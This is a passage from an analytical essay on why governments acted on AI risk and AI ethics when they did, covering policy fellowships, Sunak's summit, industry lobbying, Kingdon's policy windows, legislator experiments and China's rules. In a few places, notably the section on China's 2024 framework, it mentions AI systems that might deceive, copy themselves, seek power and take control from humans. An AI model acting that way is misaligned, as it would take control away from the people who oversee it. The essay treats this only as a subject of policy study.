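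Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme, which can include a year in a congressional office, stayed in policy or public service. Jason Matheny's career connects several of these organisations with government. He was CSET's first director, worked in Biden's White House, then took over the think tank RAND, and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board.

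None of this establishes that the fellows changed policy, the most serious suggestion in the coverage. Senator Chuck Schumer had picked up the community's language. Hendrix says that at one of his forums on AI, Schumer went round the room asking participants for their estimate of the probability of doom. But as Frazier (2024) points out in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the AI policy roadmap that a bipartisan group of senators published in May 2024 made headlines for its focus on innovation. The roadmap did include a section on guarding against AI risks. Congress, where many of the fellows worked, has still not passed a law on the dangers of advanced models.

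A researcher could test the suggestion by comparing the bills and hearings of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that applied but didn't get one.

### Advisers in London

Weiss-Blatt also cites press reports about Sunak's AI agenda as evidence of an "influence operation". People who feared human extinction did have access to British politicians. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and didn't expect humanity to survive the century, proposed a global "kill switch" for AI as a guest of the House of Lords.

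Ian Hogarth is a more important case because he ran the government's taskforce. He had published his fears about AI before his appointment, but the dates don't support the idea that he persuaded Sunak to share them. Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic more than three weeks before the government appointed Hogarth. Any suspicion about access to Sunak should fall on those company heads rather than on Hogarth.

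### Whether existential risk was an industry strategy

Kayser-Bril compares those company leaders with the American tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The executives responded to evidence that smoking was harmful by deciding to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings. He thinks AI companies have found a better trick, because warning of future dangers distracts from present ones and lets the companies present themselves as the only people who can control what they have built. He doubts that the AI leaders agreed on this at a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

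He says that American government documents from 2016 never list the collapse of society among AI's risks. But the White House report of October 2016 discussed extinction, though only to set the worry aside. The fear also long predates the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to Wiener's 1960 essay, half a century before DeepMind was founded.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now attacks it, argues almost the opposite in Hendrix's podcast, saying that the profit motive is at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. In Torres's account, Hassabis and Legg started DeepMind because they already believed that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction, and Google only later saw a chance to make money from it. Altman has likewise credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in general AI.

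Torres's chronology is better. The companies didn't invent the argument, and several of their founders probably believed it. But people can profit from a sincere belief, so it is useful to compare what the companies said about extinction with what they did about actual rules.

| Company | On extinction | On actual rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its head signed the 2023 statement and asked the US Senate for a licensing agency | Lobbied for lighter duties in the EU's AI Act, then signed the EU's code of practice |
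| Google | The head of Google DeepMind signed | Opposed high-risk rules for general-purpose models in 2022, then signed the code |
| Anthropic | Its head signed | Signed the code, and in 2026 asked for a law under which the government could block unsafe releases |
| Meta | No leader signed | Called a draft of the code "regulatory overreach" and refused to sign the final version |

The charge fits OpenAI best. It asked for strict rules in Washington, where none were close to passing, and for weaker ones in Brussels, where legislators were about to vote. OpenAI could also have obtained a licence more easily than a small competitor. Google's record is less suspicious than it looks, because it lobbied against the rules in 2022 without needing to claim that AI could cause extinction.

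Of the four companies, Meta fits Kayser-Bril's argument least well. If companies talked about extinction mainly to avoid regulation, Meta should have joined in, because it was the most eager to avoid regulation, but it didn't. Four companies are too few to settle the matter.

One former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through research papers for anything unflattering. Another said researchers needed much less evidence to claim that AI would be wonderful than to discuss its dangers. These accounts also count against the idea that fear was the sales pitch, since a company that wanted to frighten the public would presumably have welcomed alarming papers.

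Transformer makes the narrower accusation that company leaders warn AI could be catastrophic, then argue that responsible people like themselves must build it before somebody worse does. This fits the evidence better. It doesn't depend on the leaders wanting weak laws, only on their continuing to build AI, which all of them did. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and had started his own AI company, xAI, within months.

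The movement helped make this argument respectable, and at times it funded AI development. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. According to Campos and Schiff, critics within the movement say the grant sped up the race towards general AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

The commentator Anton Leicht expects newly rich employees of the AI companies to start spending their fortunes on policy within a year, and notes that only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington can take the money. In 2023 those groups could say that most of their funding came from a fortune made at Facebook. If they come to depend on people who made their money at OpenAI or Anthropic, they will find it much harder to answer the charge that their arguments serve an industry strategy.

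## What the cases share and why governments moved when they did

Donors were paying for work on AI risk by 2015, but no government set up a body to deal with it until 2023, so money alone can't explain when governments acted.

The seven cases also differ in who promoted the ideas, what they cost a government and how far they bound anyone.

| Case | Main promoters | Cost to the government | Binding? |
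|---|---|---|---|
| First answers to superintelligence, 2015–2021 | Philosophers, safety charities, famous supporters | Almost none | No |
| OECD and UNESCO principles | Civil servants, academics, companies, unions | Very little | No |
| EU high-risk rules | An expert group and Commission lawyers | New regulators, complaints from industry | Yes, but most duties start in December 2027 or later |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Legislators, and campaigners from both camps | Conflict with American and European companies | Yes, since August 2025 |
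| Responses to the extinction statement | AI researchers and company heads | None | No |
| Bletchley and the safety institutes | Sunak and his advisers | Staff and budgets | No |
| US executive orders | Presidents and security officials | Little money, some friction with companies | Only Biden's reporting duty, until Trump revoked it |

In nearly all of these cases, governments chose measures that people could support for different reasons, as Stix and Maas recommend. None of the binding rules requires anyone to accept Bostrom's conclusion.

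The sharpest difference is that governments acted on AI ethics before they acted on AI risk. The OECD and UNESCO had adopted their principles, and the Commission had proposed its high-risk rules, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On AI risk, governments had by then produced little except statements, and every legal duty and testing body came later.

### Policy windows

The best-known theory of why governments suddenly act on a subject they have long ignored comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist, in a book of 1984. He described three streams of activity that run largely separately:

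- In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should fix, often after a disaster or a striking statistic.
- In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions and discard those that look unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to lawmakers.
- In the politics stream, elections, changes of government and the public mood make leaders more or less willing to act.

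A policy window is a short period in which all three streams coincide, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call a fleeting opportunity to join them. Attention soon moves elsewhere, so advocates usually need to have their solution ready before the window opens. According to a summary of Kingdon in the Commons Social Change Library, a window can open when the administration changes and close when a crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single solution emerges.

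The theory explains the EU's behaviour well. A new Commission took office in December 2019 under a president who had promised a law on AI. The expert group's trial of its checklist had shown where existing law fell short, and product-safety law offered a way to fill the gaps. The EU did not need a startling advance in AI to act. When ChatGPT arrived three years later, the EU was already negotiating a bill and had draft text on general-purpose systems, which legislators could strengthen. In Washington no bill on advanced AI was close to passing, and Biden used an executive order.

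Some campaigners wanted much more from the Bletchley summit. *Taking control* (2023) proposed limits on the computing power available for AI and a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory where scientists from the signatory countries would work together on safety. It cited a poll in which 82 per cent preferred to slow AI down. Governments adopted neither proposal. Sunak chose testing, for which he already had a taskforce, a budget and promises of access from companies. The public apparently favoured the campaigners, but testing could go ahead without the treaty and new international body that their plan would have needed.

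Kingdon mainly explained how subjects get onto the agenda, and many go no further. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats the failure to adopt a policy that has reached the agenda as a separate puzzle. Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons are a good example of this failure.

The theory's main weakness is that it is too easy to apply afterwards. A historian can find a problem, a solution and a favourable mood behind any government action, and can explain any inaction by saying that one of them was missing. Schiff partly tested the theory by searching his 63 American documents for the events that are supposed to draw attention to a problem. Forty documents mentioned a technical advance, a win at a game, a military development or something similar, while only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Ethical language had therefore spread through the government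 with little sign that scandals over biased software had helped, although Schiff allows that the scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without agencies writing about them.

### Communities of experts

*Who Is a Stream?* points out that Kingdon's theory does not specify who acts in each stream. One answer is an epistemic community, which Haas's *Introduction* (1992) defines as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim.

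In Haas's account, officials who face a technical question they can't judge, such as what a gas is doing to the ozone layer, turn to specialists for advice. The specialists' explanations shape what officials think their country's interests are. If the government then hires some of these specialists or gives them a permanent role, their influence can outlast the original crisis.

Britain's taskforce fits this pattern closely. In 2021 the government wasn't sure it had the expertise to judge long-term AI risk, and in 2023 it started hiring researchers who could. The people who signed the extinction statement fit much less well, because they had no common policy.

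Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds the hypothesis that more united groups are more persuasive. The history of AI gives this limited support. AI risk researchers seem to have been more united than AI ethics researchers, yet governments endorsed AI ethics first. Unity also has a drawback, since outsiders learn less from agreement among people who all read the same forums. Navaie describes this as a risk of monoculture and proposes compulsory disclosure so that outsiders can challenge the group's claims.

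Critics cited by Cross doubt that experts have such easy access to decision-makers, and suspect that some experts are pursuing their own careers or their own country's interests. Others question whether the experts are right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this much official concern about AI needs an equally strong argument, and disputes recent versions of the claim that machines will tend to seek power. That dispute matters for whether governments should have acted, but it can't explain the timing, because Bostrom's argument was much the same in 2023 as in 2014.

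### Belfield's forecasts

In a February 2020 paper, Belfield used five factors from Cross to explain the successes of what he called the AI community and to predict whether those successes would continue. Cross had condensed the factors from other scholars' work. The factors can be compared with what happened next.

| Factor that helps experts | Belfield's forecast in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
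| The issue is uncertain and politically prominent | It would stay so, though the sense of crisis might fade | It became far more prominent, and alarm rose in 2023 |
| Experts have access to decision-makers | Access would continue | It did in 2023; from 2025 the White House favoured opponents of regulation |
| There is good data, and the experts' aims suit existing institutions | Data would improve, but a lack of it might hold back a ban on autonomous weapons | Governments began to produce test data, and there is still no ban |
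| Experts work on the early or technical stages of policy | The debate would settle and they would have to work on later stages | They did work on EU amendments, but general-purpose models also restarted the debate |
| Experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Unclear; supporters of military work might prove more united | The risk and ethics camps quarrelled, and Google dropped its promise about weapons |

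Belfield judged the individual factors well but the overall direction less well. He thought that "the window of influence may be shrinking", though it was unlikely to close. Three years later it opened much wider. By June 2023 policymakers were in "a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). He had, however, named the most likely reason his forecast might fail, which was that jumps in AI ability could keep creating new policy problems. He gave language models as one example, months before OpenAI released GPT-3.

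He also warned that AI might become more of a party-political subject. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found that it did. They surveyed 129 American state legislative offices in 2021 and 2022 and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI. At first AI was not associated with either party, so a bill's supporters could link it to whichever subject caused the least disagreement. That became harder as AI became linked to subjects each party already had views on and as mild bills gave way to stricter ones. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they approached answered the survey, but the case studies suggest the same pattern.

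A bigger problem with Belfield's method is that it groups everyone from campaigners against killer robots to researchers on biased software into one community. By Haas's definition, members of a community must share beliefs about cause and effect, and the quarrels of 2023 showed that many of these people didn't.

### Six explanations and what each predicts

Both theories describe conditions that help an idea, but neither identifies which of the proposed causes mattered most in these cases. Six causes come up often, and each implies a prediction that could prove false.

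| Explanation | What it predicts | Where it fits best | Where it fits worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible jumps in AI ability | Action soon after each jump, little in between | Biden's order, Bletchley and the deal on the AI Act | The OECD principles and the EU's proposal of 2021 |
| Endorsement by eminent scientists | Action after each major endorsement | The speeches of mid-2023 | The weak response to Hawking and the letter of 2015 |
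| Funded networks | Action that grows with the money | Official wording about loss of control | The years 2016 to 2022 |
| Company interests | Weak rules, or rules that mostly burden rivals | Voluntary testing and self-checks | The EU's duties for the largest models |
| Ready-made legal templates | Binding rules where an old law can be adapted | The EU's high-risk rules | Autonomous weapons |
| Rivalry between states | Governments compete to lead but spare their own companies | Britain's summit, France's defence of Mistral | The EU's costly high-risk rules |

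The first explanation, jumps in AI's abilities, explains a lot about when governments acted on AI risk but very little about when they acted on ethics. It fits the dates from 2023 onwards. Biden signed his order 11 months after ChatGPT's release, Britain launched its institute the same week, and the EU reached its deal a month later. The most visible earlier jump was in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The White House report followed seven months later, but the OECD's principles came more than three years after the match, and the Commission's proposal more than five. GPT-3 appeared ten months before the proposal, but the Commission left such models out of its text, so it was evidently not reacting to them.

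The scientists' influence is hard to separate from the effect of progress in AI. The same progress that alarmed governments changed Hinton's mind, so it may have caused both his warning and their response. The extinction statement also came too late to have started the British government's change of mind. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, but no government imposed one.

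Scientists may still decide what a country argues about, though a newspaper debate may not lead to a government decision. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. They found, in preliminary results, that academics led the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. They also expected to find that the debate had become more concerned with risk.

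The public seems to have had less influence on politicians when the subject was AI ethics. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Politicians tended to talk more about AI in general, or about its economic side, after the public did, but this was not true of ethics. Schiff cautions that such a pattern can only hint at causes.

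The clearest mismatch in timing is between the networks' funding and government action. Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk since 2016, but for most of the next seven years governments did little beyond research and monitoring. Think tanks and fellowships take years to have an effect, which could reasonably explain the delay, but if they brought about the action in 2023, their influence should have kept growing as their funding did. The case is much stronger that the networks shaped what governments said once they were ready to act. Officials who had to set out their fears about advanced models quickly could draw on years of work on deception, self-copying and resistance to control.

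Company interests explain the form of many measures, including what they lack. Britain's testing came without the threat of a veto, and under the EU's high-risk rules companies mostly check their own products. Lobbying can much less easily explain why governments took these measures up, because a company that wanted to be left alone had no reason to want a summit on whether its product might escape control.

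Old laws helped governments that wanted to move quickly. The EU adapted product-safety law, Biden adapted the Defense Production Act, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. These laws were decades old, so they can't explain why governments acted when they did. A precedent isn't always enough, either. Campaigners against autonomous weapons could point to treaties on landmines and blinding lasers, but there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

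Rivalry needs the most care as an explanation, because people use it to explain both regulation and the refusal to regulate. If it is right, governments should compete for leadership when leading costs little and back away when it costs their own companies money. Britain's summit fits this prediction. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) saw considerable advantages and no obvious drawbacks for Britain in hosting it, and called it something of a coup for Sunak. It also mentions press reports that the Americans had "upstaged" him with Biden's order. The EU's high-risk rules fit badly, because they imposed costs on European companies before rival powers had done anything similar.

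Sunak's own interest in the subject also mattered to some degree. The Institute for Government (2023) described a turbulent run-up to the summit, with critics attacking its guest list and the American vice president confirming her attendance only a week beforehand. A less interested prime minister could have quietly shrunk the event, but Sunak gave a major speech about it.

### An experiment on state legislators

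All of this evidence is observational. Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, conducted an experiment in late 2021. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed the offices of all American state legislators, more than 7,300 in total, and randomly assigned each office one of six messages.

Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control group got only basic facts about the think tank and a link to its website. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked to register for a webinar about AI, or attended it.

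Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control message. In their summary for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked at least as well as expert information. Messages about social harm did as well as messages about the economy, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices engaged much more in states with well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

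The 30 per cent is a relative increase. It could mean that 13 in every 100 offices responded to a story, compared with 10 for the control message, or fewer than 3 compared with 2. The summary doesn't give the response rate for the control message, so its readers can't tell how many legislators changed their behaviour.

A click is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, because an office may open a story out of curiosity or register for a webinar to argue with it. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) measured something closer to policy, namely whether legislators publicly supported measures by cosponsoring a bill or posting on Twitter. Between 2016 and 2018 they ran four experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators expert information about real bills and budget items on veterans and higher education. The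 lobbyists had no detectable effect on public support. Several of those contacted thanked a lobbyist for writing without taking a position.

In one of the experiments, a legislative staff member gave other legislators the same briefings on the veterans' bills. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills, this raised support by about 4 percentage points. The information could persuade legislators, but they seem to have trusted it only when it came from someone who worked in the legislature.

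That result makes the fellowships in Washington look more important than the open letters, because a fellow works inside the office. But it doesn't settle the matter, because the staff member was non-partisan and the subject was help for veterans, whereas the fellows deal with a disputed subject and an outside foundation paid for many of them. The emails of 2021 also didn't concern human extinction, but they suggest that in a quiet year before ChatGPT, a good story could get a busy office to look at AI. Advocates of either idea achieved about as much in most legislatures at the time.

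### China

China is a useful comparison because its officials faced the same technology with very different advisers. It had no close equivalent of the foundations and fellowships that promoted concern about AI risk in Washington. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applies Kingdon's theory to the Gulf monarchies, where top-down national plans direct all three streams. Something similar is probably true of China, although the study doesn't cover it.

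China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan in July 2017 to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set a timetable for regulation, with the first ethical norms due by 2020 and the first laws by 2025. AlphaGo had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie only six weeks earlier, too late to have prompted a plan of this size, although many writers credit the defeat with doing so. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol the year before and the American AI plans of 2016 came early enough to have influenced it.

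In June 2019, less than four weeks after the OECD's ministers met, an expert committee appointed by China's science ministry issued eight principles, including fairness, privacy and keeping AI safe and controllable. China had not endorsed the OECD's text, but it clearly didn't need OECD membership or the participation of Western campaigners to produce a similar list.

Binding rules followed quickly because China already had a system for controlling what people see online. Its rules on recommendation algorithms required companies to file details of influential algorithms with the internet regulator. In November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, officials signed rules on synthetic images, sound and text. The regulator published draft rules on generative AI (systems like ChatGPT that produce text or images) in April 2023, less than five months after that release. The final version took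 effect on 15 August, while the EU was still negotiating.

The rules require AI services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to take steps against discrimination. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment. Officials eased some demands in the final text and exempted models that companies develop but don't offer to the public. The rules don't mention loss of control, and regulators who feared it probably wouldn't have exempted unreleased models.

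The fear of losing control entered an official Chinese framework later, in September 2024. The voluntary framework, published by a national standards committee, warned that future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version a year later discussed the danger at greater length. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration before the first version appeared. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, had also signed a joint statement in Beijing that named self-copying and power-seeking as lines no AI system should cross. The similarity between the statement and the framework suggests that the scientists had some influence, but it doesn't prove it.

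### Which explanations survive

The Chinese case strengthens two explanations: a visible jump in AI's abilities and a system of regulation that was easy to extend. Together they produced binding rules within nine months in a country where foreign donors had little influence. The case also narrows what can be credited to the networks. The new rules dealt with political speech, a long-standing worry of the government's own, and loss of control appeared only after scientists had worked to put it on the international agenda.

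The most plausible account of the years up to 2024 is therefore that different causes explain different parts of what governments did. ChatGPT largely explains why governments acted on AI risk in 2023. A promise made by the new Commission better explains the EU's earlier proposal. Existing law mostly determined which duties could be binding, while companies and their home governments pushed to keep those duties light. Expert networks supplied much of the language. Endorsement by scientists probably helped by making the subject respectable for politicians, but it almost never came without one of the other causes.

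This account uses six explanations, several of them overlapping, for only seven main cases, so a patient person could make almost any combination fit. The fairest check is to apply the same reasoning to events it was not based on.

### The American reversal and return

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, even though most of the six explanations suggested it would be kept. AI models were more capable than in 2023, the same scientists were still giving warnings, grants for AI policy had grown, and the legal basis for the reporting duty hadn't changed.

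Company interests and rivalry with China better explain why Trump revoked Biden's AI order, because he said he wanted to remove barriers to innovation and secure American dominance. But rivalry alone would have led him to keep part of the order. A president who wants to stay ahead of China has good reason to know whether an American model can help an enemy build weapons, yet Trump revoked the requirement to report such tests along with the rest of the order.

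Who held office was also a cause, one that belongs to Kingdon's politics stream. Biden's order combined tests for dangerous abilities with measures on equity and civil rights, so a president from the other party had strong reasons to revoke all of it. Jacobson and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the states, where cooperation weakened as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over.

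A change of government doesn't always have this effect. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 and kept his institute, though it changed the name and dropped some of the work on bias. The institute wasn't closely tied to either side of a partisan dispute.

The return of June 2026 also supports the first explanation. Models had become good enough at breaking into computer systems to worry security officials, and Trump responded with voluntary tests. Within days, his officials also used export controls, an old legal tool. Neither a new statement by scientists nor a surge of grants seems to have been necessary. Rivalry fits the emphasis on national security. Company interests fit the voluntary tests but not the order against Anthropic.

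A jump in AI's abilities can evidently make a president return to a subject he had dismissed. He still chooses which of its dangers to take seriously, and Trump left out unfairness and the risk of AI evading human control.
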